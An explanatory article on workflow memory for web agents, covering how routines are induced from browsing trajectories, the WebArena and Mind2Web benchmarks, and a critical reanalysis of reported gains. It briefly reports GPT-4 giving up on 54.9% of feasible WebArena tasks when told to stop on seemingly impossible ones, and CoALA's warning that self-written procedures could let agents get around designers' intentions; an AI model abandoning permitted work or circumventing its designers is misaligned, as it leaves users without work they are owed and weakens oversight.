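# Workflow memory for web agents and how it is built from past browsing

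## Web agents, their trajectories and the two main benchmarks

A web agent is a language model that operates websites on a person's behalf. It reads a page, clicks or types, then reads the next page, and continues until it judges the task finished. Workflow memory gives the agent a store of short written routines drawn from earlier attempts, such as "search for a product and sort the results", which it can read when it starts a new task. This changes the model's input but not its weights. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) described a way for a language model to write these routines itself. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test and extend this method, abbreviated AWM.

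### A shopping task, step by step

A web agent asked to "put dry cat food in my cart" at an online shop receives that instruction and a text version of the shop's front page. A browser holds every page as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), but much of that tree is layout that is irrelevant to the task. Many agents therefore read the accessibility tree instead, which *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes as the subset of the DOM that matters for displaying the page's contents. It lists each element with its role (link, button, text box), its text, and properties such as whether it can take keyboard focus. WebArena's software also puts a number in front of each element. An agent that reads "[1582] Add to Cart" can press the button with the command "click [1582]", so it chooses from a numbered list instead of having to find the right spot on the screen.

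The cat-food task might then run like this:

1. The front page contains a search box [21] and a search button [22]. The agent types "dry cat food" into [21].
2. The page now shows the filled box. The agent clicks [22].
3. A results page appears, on which [304] is a link to a bag of dry cat food. The agent clicks [304].
4. The product page contains "[1582] Add to Cart". The agent clicks [1582].

The next page shows one item in the cart, and the agent issues the stop action.

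Wang and colleagues write one turn of this loop as L(q, M, o) → a, followed by T(s, a) → s′. Here L is the language model, q the instruction, M a text memory, o the agent's observation of the current page, and a the action. T is the website's response, which takes it from state s to state s′. The loop ends when the model issues the stop action or reaches a step limit. For a plain agent, M contains only the documentation of built-in actions such as CLICK and TYPE, and workflow memory in its basic form just adds more text to M.

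A trajectory is the record of one attempt, containing the instruction and then each page observation with the action taken on it. A workflow is a named, reusable routine taken from one or more trajectories. It has a description of its purpose and a list of steps. In AWM, each step consists of a sentence on the state of the page, the reasoning behind the action, and the action itself. The cat-food trajectory could yield a workflow named "search for a product", whose two steps are to type {product-name} into the search box and then click the search button. The placeholder {product-name} replaces "dry cat food". The workflow must also omit the element numbers, because the same box may have a different number on the next visit. It leaves out adding the product to the cart, since people search a shop for many reasons other than buying. The agent's workflow memory is its stored set of workflows.

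### Memory of how to do things

An agent needs a store of this kind because language models are stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program saves it and puts it back into the prompt. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) starts from this point and introduces CoALA, a framework that divides an agent's memory into working memory, for the current decision, and three long-term kinds with names from psychology. In the shop example, episodic memory would hold last Tuesday's attempt to buy cat food, including its pages and clicks. Semantic memory would hold facts, such as free delivery above a certain sum. Procedural memory would hold the way to search the shop. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly lists workflows as procedural memory, alongside skills and routines.

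The three kinds of memory fail in different ways, which is the practical reason to keep them separate. A newer fact should replace an outdated one, whereas a passing experience can fade. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes CoALA for naming this difference without giving the two kinds separate rules for updating and decay. A procedure is in effect a prediction that certain steps will work on pages the agent has not yet opened, and it can be wrong even if it accurately records a past success.

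The term "procedural memory" has broadened since 2023. CoALA used it for the model's weights and the agent's own code, and warned that writing to this memory is much riskier than writing to the other stores, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent get around its designers' intentions. Later authors also include routines that an agent distils from experience, which *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) distinguishes from episodic traces. These psychological terms do not imply that a language model remembers as people do. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat them only as design vocabulary and warn against reading more into them.

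### Starting afresh, and two earlier remedies

An agent without memory solves each task separately, so it can't learn from its earlier successes or failures. After finding cat food for one customer, it has to work out how to use the search box again when the next wants a dog lead. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this problem in 2023. Many of their test tasks were variations on a template, and GPT-4 completed every variation for only four of the 61 templates whose results they charted. Some of this inconsistency arises because the variations differ in difficulty, since "fork all repos from Facebook" takes far more work than forking one repository. Still, they thought an obvious thing to try was memory that lets an agent reuse successful strategies.

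The simplest such memory keeps whole examples. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stored successful trajectories, indexed each by its website, domain and task description, and retrieved the most similar ones for each new task. The agent then read them as worked examples before acting. Because a single web page can fill a model's entire context (the amount of text it can take in at once), Synapse also shortens the pages. On real websites it keeps only the five most promising elements of the current page and three of each earlier one, while the method it competed with kept 50. The shortened page included the correct element only 53% of the time, compared with 86% with 50 elements, but the agent's step-by-step accuracy still rose.

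With GPT-3.5, shortening the pages raised the share of correct steps by 32% relative to that rival method. Showing the model complete trajectories brought the gain to 50%. Retrieving similar trajectories from memory, the part of Synapse that most resembles workflow memory, added the least, bringing the gain to 56%.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why whole examples fall short. A full trajectory for dry cat food contains many details specific to that task, and an agent that has just read it may favour elements that resemble those in the example, whether or not they suit the new task. Complete tasks also seldom recur, though parts of them, such as searching or logging in, often do.

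Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023), in *SteP*, instead wrote the reusable parts by hand. Their library for the WebArena benchmark has 14 routines, which they call policies. Each is a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask. A routine can call another routine or itself. For example, to find every commit by one user across all repositories, a list-searching routine goes through the repositories and calls a new copy of itself to search the commits in each. A stack tracks which routine is active and where control returns when it finishes. One routine for searching orders handles six types of request, which cover 30 tasks.

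SteP completed about 33% of WebArena's tasks, against 15% for the best earlier agent compared. Part of that gap comes from the added instructions and examples, which the earlier agent lacked, rather than from splitting them into separate routines. A fairer comparison is with a single prompt that joined the instructions and examples from the whole library, up to a cap of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which reached 23% on the same model. The cap may have excluded some material, but the result suggests that an agent does better when it reads only the guidance it needs at the moment than when it reads all of it.

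The drawback is that someone who knows each new kind of website has to spot its recurring subtasks and write the prompts by hand. Sodhi and colleagues name the automatic discovery of such routines from experience as future work, and AWM attempts it.

### WebArena: did the task get done?

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena from working copies of four common kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects, and the administration pages of an online store. The sites use data from their real counterparts, and WebArena also includes extras such as a map and English Wikipedia. Researchers run the sites on their own machines and can reset them to the same starting state, so they avoid the CAPTCHAs, redesigns and changing stock of the live web.

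WebArena has 812 tasks. Some ask for information ("When was the last time I bought shampoo"), some for a particular page, and some for a change to the site, such as a new post or a deleted review. The tasks come from templates with slots, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", which are filled in several different ways. WebArena reports 241 templates, an average of about 3.3 tasks each, though its section on human performance gives the number as 170, as does SteP. On either count, many tasks are nearly identical, so a workflow from one can help with others from the same template. A high score on the full set therefore does not by itself show that workflows transfer to different kinds of tasks.

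WebArena's ground-truth evaluator checks the outcome of a task, whatever steps the agent took. If the task asks for information, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. It does this by exact match, by checking that the answer contains the key terms, or, where the wording can vary, by asking GPT-4 whether the two mean the same thing. If the task changes something on a site, a small program inspects the site. For example, if the instruction was to ask on the New York forum whether one needs a car there, the program opens the latest post and checks both the forum and the text. The resulting task success rate is the share of whole tasks completed correctly.

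A few tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop publishes no telephone number, so an agent asked to find it should answer that it cannot. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, the best result in the 2023 paper. Other methods that add text to a prompt could also lower an agent's success rate.

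Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24% of the tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work unfinished, so a careful agent could score higher. Some later work, including *WebATLAS* (2025), uses WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks that other researchers selected for quality. Scores on the subset are not directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

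### Mind2Web: was each step the recorded one?

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) covers a broad range of tasks on 137 real websites. Paid annotators proposed the tasks and carried them out in a browser while software recorded every page and action. After checking, 2,350 tasks remained, with an average of 7.3 actions each. The agent works from these recordings rather than live sites. At each step it receives the recorded page and has to predict which element the annotator acted on next, which operation they used (click, type or select an option) and any text they entered.

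Four measures follow from this:

- Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element.
- Action F1, which Deng and colleagues call operation F1, compares the predicted operation with the recorded one word by word, so typing "cat food" for "dry cat food" earns partial credit.
- Step success rate is the share of steps with both the right element and the right operation.
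- Task success rate is the share of tasks in which every step succeeds.

Suppose that the annotator had recorded the cat-food task, and that the agent errs only at the third step:

| Step | Recorded action | Agent's prediction | Element | Action F1 | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "dry cat food" in the search box | Same | Right | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | Click the search button | Same | Right | 100% | Yes |
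| 3 | Click the second product | Click the first product | Wrong | 100% | No |
| 4 | Click "Add to Cart" | Same | Right | 100% | Yes |

Element accuracy and step success are both 75%. Action F1 is 100% because a click was the right operation even where the agent clicked the wrong link. The task counts as a failure. Real results show the same gap between steps and tasks. The largest model that Deng and colleagues trained on their data got 52.0% of steps right on the easiest test set but completed 5.2% of the tasks. An agent with 75% step success would finish only about 13% of seven-step tasks if its errors fell at random.

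The test tasks form three sets, each less similar than the last to the 1,009 training tasks. The cross-task set has 252 new tasks on websites that also occur in the training data. The cross-website set has 177 tasks on unfamiliar websites from familiar domains, such as travel or shopping. The cross-domain set has 912 tasks from two whole domains, information and services, that the training data leaves out. Scores were more than ten points lower on the second and third sets than on the first, but the second and third had similar scores. Deng and colleagues infer that the difficulty lies more in how individual sites work than in their subject matter. The outline of a workflow may therefore transfer well between sites while its exact clicks do not.

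MindAct, the agent from the same paper, is the baseline in many later comparisons. It uses a small model to shortlist elements and a large one to choose among them. To save money, Deng and colleagues ran the GPT-4 version on only 50 tasks per set, so its task success rate of 2.0% on each set means it completed one task in each.

Scoring against one recorded path can also mark valid actions as wrong. If the first product in the example was also dry cat food, it would have satisfied the customer, but the step would still count as wrong. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that other valid paths fail, and they reduce the problem by accepting equivalent elements on the same page. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that its agent still lost credit for choosing elements that did the same thing but were deeper in the page's structure, and for clicking on a text box before typing in it.

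In the fourth row of the table, the agent still received the recorded product page and a list of the correct earlier actions, despite its mistake at step three. An agent on Mind2Web never has to recover from its own errors, so a misleading workflow can cause errors only at the steps where it misleads the agent. On WebArena, a wrong click changes the page from which every later action starts.

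## Turning trajectories into workflows

The recordings in Mind2Web and an agent's own attempts on WebArena are both trajectories, and AWM's induction step can turn either kind into workflows. Wang and colleagues give this step a compact notation. An experience e = (q, P) consists of the instruction q and the steps P = (p₁, …, pₙ), and each step p = (o, a) pairs the agent's observation with its action. Induction, I, takes a set of experiences E and returns a set of workflows W:

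I(E) → W = {(d₁, P₁), (d₂, P₂), …}

A workflow therefore has the same structure as an experience, except that a description d of a general goal replaces the instruction for a specific task. The workflows W are added to the agent's memory M, and the agent then chooses its actions by L(q, M + W, o) → a.

A workflow step also includes the reasoning behind the action. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one step for looking up an order contains the page state "Order {id} is shown", the reasoning that the order has been found and the task can end, and the action stop().

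### The induction prompt

A language model does the induction, and Wang and colleagues use the same prompt for both benchmarks. It presents a list of web tasks, each with its instruction and the actions that solved it, and has these requirements:

- Find sequences of actions that recur across several tasks, and write out each one as a workflow.
- Write only sub-routines that tasks commonly reuse, with at least two steps each.
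- Avoid workflows that resemble or overlap one another.
- Replace whatever varies, such as typed text and button labels, with a descriptive variable name.

The request for sub-routines keeps the model from simply restating a whole errand. To carry out the procedure on trajectories collected in advance, one would:

1. Sort the trajectories by website, since AWM keeps a separate memory for each site.
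2. Paste all the trajectories from one site into a single prompt with the instructions above.
3. Run the model. On Mind2Web, Wang and colleagues used the same model for induction as for browsing.
4. Split the output at the blank lines and store each piece as a separate workflow.
5. Add the site's workflows to the text that the agent reads before it acts.

The repetition requirement suits a batch of trajectories, which the model can compare with one another. When an agent learns from its own attempts one at a time, however, induction takes a single new trajectory as input, which Wang and colleagues write as I(e). The model has no other trajectory to compare it with, so it has to guess which parts other tasks will need.

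### Two shopping trajectories become one workflow

Suppose that an agent has completed two tasks at the same invented shop:

| Step | "Buy the cheapest dog lead in stock" | "How much is the cheapest desk lamp?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "dog lead" in search box [21] | Type "desk lamp" in search box [21] |
| 2 | Click search button [22] | Click search button [22] |
| 3 | Choose "Price: low to high" in menu [118] | Choose "Price: low to high" in menu [126] |
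| 4 | The first result is out of stock, so click the second [311] | The first result is a replacement bulb and the next is a lamp for $14, so answer "$14" and stop |
| 5 | Click "Add to Cart" [1490] | |
| 6 | The cart shows one item, so stop | |

The first three actions recur, so a model that follows the prompt might write this:

```
Search for a product and sort the results
On a shop page with a search box, this workflow lists
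matching products in a chosen order.
```

1. State: The page has a search box.
   Reasoning: I need to find {product-name}, so I enter it here.
   Action: fill({search-box}, {product-name})
2. State: The search box contains {product-name}.
   Reasoning: I submit the search.
   Action: click({search-button})
3. State: The page lists results and has a sort menu.
   Reasoning: The task depends on {sort-order}, so I sort by it.
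   Action: select_option({sort-menu}, {sort-order})
```

An agent can now use these steps to buy kettles or curtains, without the distracting details of a dog-lead purchase. However, both tasks involved sorting from low to high, so the placeholder {sort-order} relies on the untested but probably correct assumption that the shop's other sort options work the same way.

The checks at step four have disappeared. One agent noticed that the first dog lead was out of stock, and the other that the first "lamp" was a bulb. Each problem came up only once, so a prompt that selects for repetition leaves both out. The bulb check is harder to preserve because the agent dealt with the problem by reading further down the page, without performing an action that would mark the check. The prompt describes each task as an instruction and a series of actions.

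The workflow also omits the stopping rules. One task was finished when the cart held an item and the other when the agent knew a price, but the workflow ends at a sorted list. The first result in that list is a bulb, so an agent that chose it without checking would buy the wrong item.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, observed the same loss in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Abstraction removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. Lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere then misled the agent in tasks where it had to clean the object first.

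AWM's format can include such conditions, as in the stop() step for the order. But the prompt has no instruction to include them, so whether a workflow has any depends on the model that writes it.

### What the published workflows look like

The examples that Wang and colleagues print follow their definition only loosely. A Mind2Web workflow for Amazon, search_and_sort, opens with one sentence that places the agent on the search results page. Each of the four lines that follow gives an element's role, its label and an operation, such as typing {search-term} into a text box labelled "Search Amazon", but no page state or reasoning. The WebArena examples alternate sentences with code, and usually a single sentence covers both the state and the reasoning.

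Some placeholders hide a decision the agent has to make. In a workflow for entering flight details, the agent types a city and then clicks {best-popup-option}. "Best" presumably means the right airport for this traveller, but the workflow includes no way to identify it.

Three of the five WebArena examples also keep raw element numbers. The one for a discussion forum opens the list of forums with click('42'). On GitLab, the agent types a repository's name into element 130 and later clicks 311, which only a comment in the code identifies as the "Contributors" link. A workflow for travel times on the map uses four fixed numbers. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it gives typed text and button strings as examples of what to replace and doesn't mention element numbers. A number may well refer to the same element on the next visit to WebArena's unchanging copies of websites, but on a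 live site it could easily refer to a different one.

*Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (2026) tests an alternative that describes elements by their meaning. On new Mind2Web tasks from familiar websites, the method's step success rate was 48.5%, against 45.1% for AWM. On unfamiliar websites, it improved on AWM by 6.0%. The paper attributes the gain on unfamiliar websites to AWM's dependence on site-specific identifiers. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because AWM's printed Mind2Web workflows already identify elements by role and label. The new method also organizes its memory into a hierarchy of intents and stages, which could account for part of the difference.

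### Sub-routines or whole trajectories?

To find out how much the model's rewriting contributes, Wang and colleagues compared it with a rule-based method that uses no language model. The method first lists the types of action in each trajectory, so clicking element 12, clicking element 30 and typing "cat" into element 44 becomes CLICK → CLICK → TYPE. It groups trajectories that have the same sequence and keeps one at random from each group. It then deletes clicks and typing actions whose element number has the wrong format, because the browser could not have executed them. The resulting workflow still covers the task from beginning to end and contains the original values.

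On WebArena with GPT-4, the agent completed 35.6% of tasks with these rule-based workflows and 35.5% with model-written ones, a difference of about one task in 812. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that earlier papers on web agents nearly always report one self-improving run, which can't show whether a difference this small is real. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) ran AWM three times on each of four WebArena sites with newer models, and the standard deviation of its success rate ranged from 0.6 to 3.2 points across sites and models.

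A comparable agent without workflows completed only 15.0% of the tasks, and both kinds of workflow raised that by about 20 points. On this benchmark, records of earlier successes on the site therefore helped about equally whether or not a model had turned them into general sub-routines.

However, WebArena favours whole trajectories because many of its tasks share a template. The rule-based method also uses the template labels to keep one trajectory per template, and an agent on a real website would not have those labels. Wang and colleagues built a smaller test set with one task per template, where whole trajectories should be less useful, but they report a score there only for model-written workflows. The tie therefore does not show whether abstraction helps when tasks differ more from one another.

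Model-written workflows reduced the number of steps per task from 6.3 to 5.9. Wang and colleagues inspected the workflows by hand and found that whole trajectories sometimes contain unnecessary steps, which the agent then follows.

Abstraction has a small advantage on Mind2Web, whose tasks vary more. The table shows this comparison and two others, all on new tasks from familiar websites. It also includes MindAct, the baseline without workflows.

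| Model | Form of the workflows | Element accuracy | Step success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None (MindAct) | 41.6% | 36.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4 | Whole trajectories, chosen by rule | 49.5% | 43.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4 | Model-written, actions as code | 50.6% | 45.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | Model-written, actions in words | 51.2% | 45.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Page state in prose | 39.0% | 34.6% | 2.8% |
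| GPT-3.5 | Page state as filtered HTML | 38.1% | 33.8% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Page state as both | 37.1% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

AWM beats MindAct by 8.9 points of step success. Rule-based workflows account for 7.2 of those points, and the model's rewriting adds the other 1.7. Rewriting also raises task success from 2.0% to 4.8%, but on 252 tasks that means only twelve completed tasks instead of five. The comparison with Synapse, which retrieves the most similar whole trajectories for each task, is better evidence that abstraction helps. With GPT-3.5, the agent got 34.6% of steps right using workflows and 30.6% using Synapse's examples.

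Later experiments with other tasks and stronger models mostly favour the original trajectories. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, compared several forms of memory directly. Their builder handles trajectories individually, without looking for repetition across tasks as AWM does. It can keep a successful trajectory word for word, have a model summarize it into an abstract script, or store both. The agent then receives the memories whose original tasks most resemble the new one. On the test split of ALFWorld, its success rates were:

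| Memory | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 35.0% | 41.3% |
| Script | 56.4% | 53.6% | 61.9% |
| Trajectory | 74.3% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| Both | 77.9% | 74.7% | 77.2% |

With all three models Fang and colleagues tested, scripts scored lower on the test split than on the development split, while trajectories scored higher. These results contradict their conclusion that scripts generalize better to new tasks and trajectories suit tasks like those already solved.

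Their results on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips under constraints, are more mixed. With GPT-4o, the score for meeting hard constraints was 12.9 without memory, 8.3 with trajectories and 5.5 with scripts. Scripts did no better than trajectories on this measure with any of the three models. This is consistent with summaries dropping conditions, but with GPT-4o the full trajectories also lowered the score.

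Zhang and colleagues tested AWM itself in a similar way in 2026. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 54% of tasks without memory, 65% with AWM's workflows and 90% with all the original trajectories in its prompt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 79%, 81% and 92%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, AWM's success rate was 0.64 with workflows from eight examples but only 0.20 with workflows from 128, the same as without memory. The success rate with raw trajectories showed no similar drop as their number grew.

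ALFWorld has only six types of task, so a stored trajectory often closely matches the new task, as also happens on WebArena. Even so, these results weaken the case for discarding trajectories after induction. A model that can read many whole examples at once needs a summary less, and the examples still contain details such as the out-of-stock dog lead.

The effect of workflows also depends on the kind of task. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) reproduces AWM's induction from the released code, using one grouped call and supplying all the resulting workflows at the start of each task. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 52.5% to 85.0% on search tasks but fell from 47.5% to 42.5% on tasks that test execution. There were 40 scenarios of each kind, so the fall is two scenarios and could be chance, while the rise is thirteen. The induction prompt selects for routines that recur in nearly the same form, as searching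 does.

### Code or words, and how much of the page

The remaining choices in AWM's format had little measurable effect. To compare code with words, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the actions in finished workflows, so that CLICK({submit-id}) became an instruction to click the submit button. Step success was 45.4% with words and 45.1% with code, but agents completed three more of the 252 tasks with code. Developers can therefore choose on practical grounds, since words are easier for people to check and code is easier to turn into functions that an agent can call.

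A workflow can describe the page state in a sentence such as "the page lists results". Wang and colleagues also tried using the page's HTML, cut down to the elements that a small model predicted to be relevant. Replacing the prose with this HTML lowered step success from 34.6% to 33.8%, and including both lowered it to 32.9%. They suggest that the extra length made the workflows harder for GPT-3.5 to use, and that irrelevant elements may have contradicted the prose. The filtered HTML contained none of the correct elements in 47% of cases, so the experiment compares prose with an unreliable extract of the page. The result is also poor evidence about current models, which are much better than GPT-3.5 at reading long inputs.

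### Longer workflows from shorter ones

AWM can also build on workflows it already has. On WebArena's map site, it induced a workflow called "find a place by its name" from the agent's early tasks. In a later task, the agent had to get the zip code of a place. It followed the stored workflow to find the place, then worked out the remaining steps itself. From the whole trajectory, AWM induced a new workflow, "get the zip code of a place".

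AWM has no separate mechanism for combining workflows. The existing workflow helps the agent complete a longer task, and AWM then induces a new workflow from that trajectory as it would from any other. In the handwritten SteP library, one routine can call another, whereas in AWM's text memory the zip-code workflow has its own copy of the steps for finding a place. If the site moved its search box, correcting the short workflow would not correct the long one. The two workflows also overlap. The induction prompt tells the model to avoid overlap, but only among workflows written together, and these were written at different points in the run.

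### Measuring a set of workflows

Success rates show whether a memory helps, but little about the workflows in it. Wang and colleagues therefore propose four measures of their quality:

| Measure | Meaning | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Workflows added to the memory | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Coverage | Share of the steps in correct trajectories that the workflows cover | – | 0.40 |
| Function overlap | Extent to which pairs of workflows for one site share short action sequences | 0.08 | 0.20 |
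| Utility rate | Share of test tasks that use workflows | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The unit of the first measure is unclear. Wang and colleagues write that induction produces 7.3 to 7.4 workflows "per example". This probably means that an agent has about seven workflows available for each task, and so about seven per site, because they describe each site's memory as a small collection. If each successful task added seven workflows, the dozens of successful shopping tasks would add hundreds to the shopping site's memory.

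For learning during use, AWM's published rule adds new workflows after each attempt that appears successful and never removes any. AWM completed 30.8% of WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, or about 58, so even one workflow from each would make the memory far larger than seven. The actual runs must have merged, replaced or skipped workflows in some way that the rule leaves out, and an implementation based on the rule alone would probably have a larger memory.

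Coverage is available only for Mind2Web, because WebArena has no recorded correct trajectories to compare with. Wang and colleagues consider 0.40 reasonable, given that the training tasks on some sites differ considerably from the test tasks, but it leaves the agent with no workflow to follow for the other 60% of steps. The utility rates are over 90%, but a task can use a workflow and still fail. None of the four measures shows whether a workflow's steps lead to the right result, so a small, varied and often-used set of workflows could score well on all of them and still contain errors.

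### Grouping similar tasks before induction

AWM puts all of a site's training trajectories into one prompt and leaves the model to notice which belong together. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGNET*, separate these jobs. MAGNET is an agent for phone apps, and it builds its workflows in three stages:

1. It collects instructions along with the action sequences that completed them.
2. It converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links every pair of instructions whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Each largest possible set in which every instruction links to every other, called a maximal clique, becomes a group.
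3. It gives a language model the trajectories of one group at a time and has it write the workflows they share.

Requiring links between all members of a group keeps dissimilar tasks out of it. For example, "buy a dog lead" might link to "buy a dog bed", and "buy a dog bed" to "compare prices of beds", while the first and last are too different to link. A method that followed chains of links would group all three. MAGNET would form two groups, with "buy a dog bed" in both.

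The prompt for the last stage closely resembles AWM's, but it requires a minimum of three steps instead of two and explicitly requires the repeated actions to occur in at least two tasks. The model must also look for repetition in meaning, so different taps that serve the same purpose can count as the same step. The workflows are more abstract than AWM's. Each has a category name, such as "Search and Install an App", and a list of high-level steps with placeholders. A separate memory of icons and buttons helps the agent find the right element on the screen.

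Zhang and colleagues provide some support for grouping. Their agent did better on household tasks when a model wrote lessons for each task type separately than when the model worked from all types at once. However, their groups came from the benchmark's labels, while MAGNET has to infer its groups from the wording of instructions. Instructions with similar wording can require different procedures. Tasks can also share a routine despite having little wording in common. For example, "buy a dog lead" and "check whether you sell lamps" both begin with a search, but if they end up in different groups, the model never processes them together. It might then write two versions of the search routine, or none if the groups contain too few examples.

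Sun and colleagues found modest gains in their own tests. With the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, adding the workflow memory raised the share of correct steps from 59.7% to 62.3% on Amex and from 48.1% to 49.7% on GUI-Odyssey, both datasets of phone tasks. Those figures measure the whole workflow memory, so they don't isolate the effect of grouping. For the same model, the workflows slightly reduced accuracy on tasks from unfamiliar templates or apps. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle when tasks are too diverse to form clear groups.

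## Learning from prepared examples or from the agent's own attempts

Induction can only produce routines for things that happen in the trajectories it receives. AWM gets these trajectories either from existing examples, such as the training recordings in Mind2Web (offline induction), or from the agent's own attempts at the tasks people give it (online induction).

### The two procedures

Offline induction happens once per website, before the agent starts work:

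1. Gather the site's training trajectories. People may have recorded them, or a model may have generated them.
2. Put all of them into one induction prompt and run it: I(E_train) → W_offline.
3. Add the resulting workflows to the agent's memory M.
4. Solve every test task on the site with this same memory, M + W_offline.

Online induction happens during use. The agent starts with a plain agent's memory, M₁, and takes the tasks one after another:

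1. Attempt task t with the current memory Mₜ. This gives an experience eₜ.
2. Have the judge, a language model without the answer key, label the attempt a success (1) or a failure (0).
3. If the label is 1, induce workflows from this one attempt, I(eₜ) → {wₜ}, and add them to the memory: Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + {wₜ}. If the label is 0, leave the memory unchanged.
4. Go on to task t + 1, and continue until no tasks remain.

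In the online procedure, the agent attempts each task once with the memory it has at the time, so the average score includes early tasks attempted with an almost empty memory. WebArena has no training set, so Wang and colleagues could run only the online procedure there. They could therefore compare the two procedures only on Mind2Web.

### How the two compare on Mind2Web

All the agents in this table use GPT-4. For each test set, the table lists the share of correct steps and then the share of completed tasks.

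| Memory | Cross-task: steps | Tasks | Cross-website: steps | Tasks | Cross-domain: steps | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MindAct) | 36.2% | 2.0% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| Offline | 45.1% | 4.8% | 33.7% | 2.3% | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| Online | 43.6% | 4.0% | 33.9% | 1.6% | 35.5% | 1.7% |
| Both | 44.5% | 1.6% | 33.3% | 1.1% | 34.1% | 1.5% |

Wang and colleagues summarize their Mind2Web result as a 24.6% improvement. This is the relative rise in step success on the cross-task set, from 36.2% to 45.1%, or 8.9 points. In their conclusion, they mistakenly call it a rise in task success. Task success never exceeds 4.8% in the table, and in four places it is below the baseline. The task success figures are weak evidence in either direction, because the MindAct baseline of 2.0% represents one completed task out of 50.

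On unfamiliar websites, workflows raised step success by 3.6 points when built from prepared examples (offline) and by 3.8 when built from the agent's own attempts (online). MindAct's score on that set comes from 50 tasks, or roughly 365 steps, so sampling error alone could easily move it by two or three points, and a gain of under four points might be chance.

The largest gains in the table, 14.0 and 16.9 points on the cross-domain set, depend on a baseline that is almost certainly wrong. Its task success rate is listed as 1.0%, which is impossible for a run of 50 tasks because it would be half a task. The row looks like MindAct with the weaker GPT-3.5, which got 17.4% of steps and 0.8% of tasks right on the cross-task set. Deng and colleagues report cross-domain step success rates of 18.6% for GPT-3.5 and 26.4% for GPT-4. Measured against GPT-4's 26.4%, the gains shrink to 6.2 points offline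 and 9.1 online.

This also undermines Wang and colleagues' claim that AWM's lead widens as the test tasks become less like the training tasks. Even against the published baseline, the lead is smallest on the cross-website set, which is in the middle of that range of similarity. Against the corrected baseline, offline workflows help less on unfamiliar domains than on familiar websites.

Workflows mainly helped the agent choose the right element. Element accuracy on the cross-task set rose from 41.6% to 50.6% offline and 50.0% online, while action F1 fell from 60.6% to 57.3% and 56.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent sometimes copies an action from a workflow when the page requires a different one, and they say it is still difficult for the agent to know when to depart from a workflow.

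MindAct also differs from AWM in both its prompt and its memory. For these tests, Wang and colleagues used the prompt format of Synapse, the earlier method that retrieves whole trajectories, but replaced the retrieved examples with workflows. In the Synapse experiments, changes to the prompt had produced most of the gain.

Synapse itself is the fairer comparison, though only GPT-3.5 results are available:

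| Method (GPT-3.5, cross-task) | Element accuracy | Step success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 20.3% | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| Synapse | 34.0% | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| AWM, offline | 39.0% | 34.6% | 2.8% |

AWM's step success rate is 17.2 points higher than MindAct's. Synapse, which retrieves examples, is 13.2 points higher than MindAct, so the advantage of workflows over retrieved examples is 4.0 points. AWM completes 2.8% of tasks and Synapse 2.4%, a difference of one task out of 252.

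### Correct examples or relevant ones

The differences between the offline and online procedures are small. Offline induction had a step success rate 1.5 points higher on the cross-task set, the two were level on the cross-website set, and online induction was 2.9 points higher on the cross-domain set. The cross-domain difference is the least likely to be noise, since that set has 912 tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a trade-off. Annotated examples are correct but may not cover the tasks the agent later faces. For Amazon, for instance, the training examples include buying items, while the test tasks involve applying for jobs at the company, so a purchase workflow doesn't help. An agent's own attempts always concern the tasks at hand, but some are wrong, and workflows built from those can lower its later performance. They conclude that offline induction is the better choice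 when good examples match the upcoming tasks, which is consistent with its small lead on the cross-task set.

But their test of offline workflows on unfamiliar sites was harsh. They picked workflows at random, from other sites in the same domain for a new website and from all domains for a new domain, so an agent on a discussion forum might have been given a workflow for filtering dresses by size. Choosing workflows by their similarity to the task would probably have helped, so the cross-domain result reflects random selection more than prepared examples in general.

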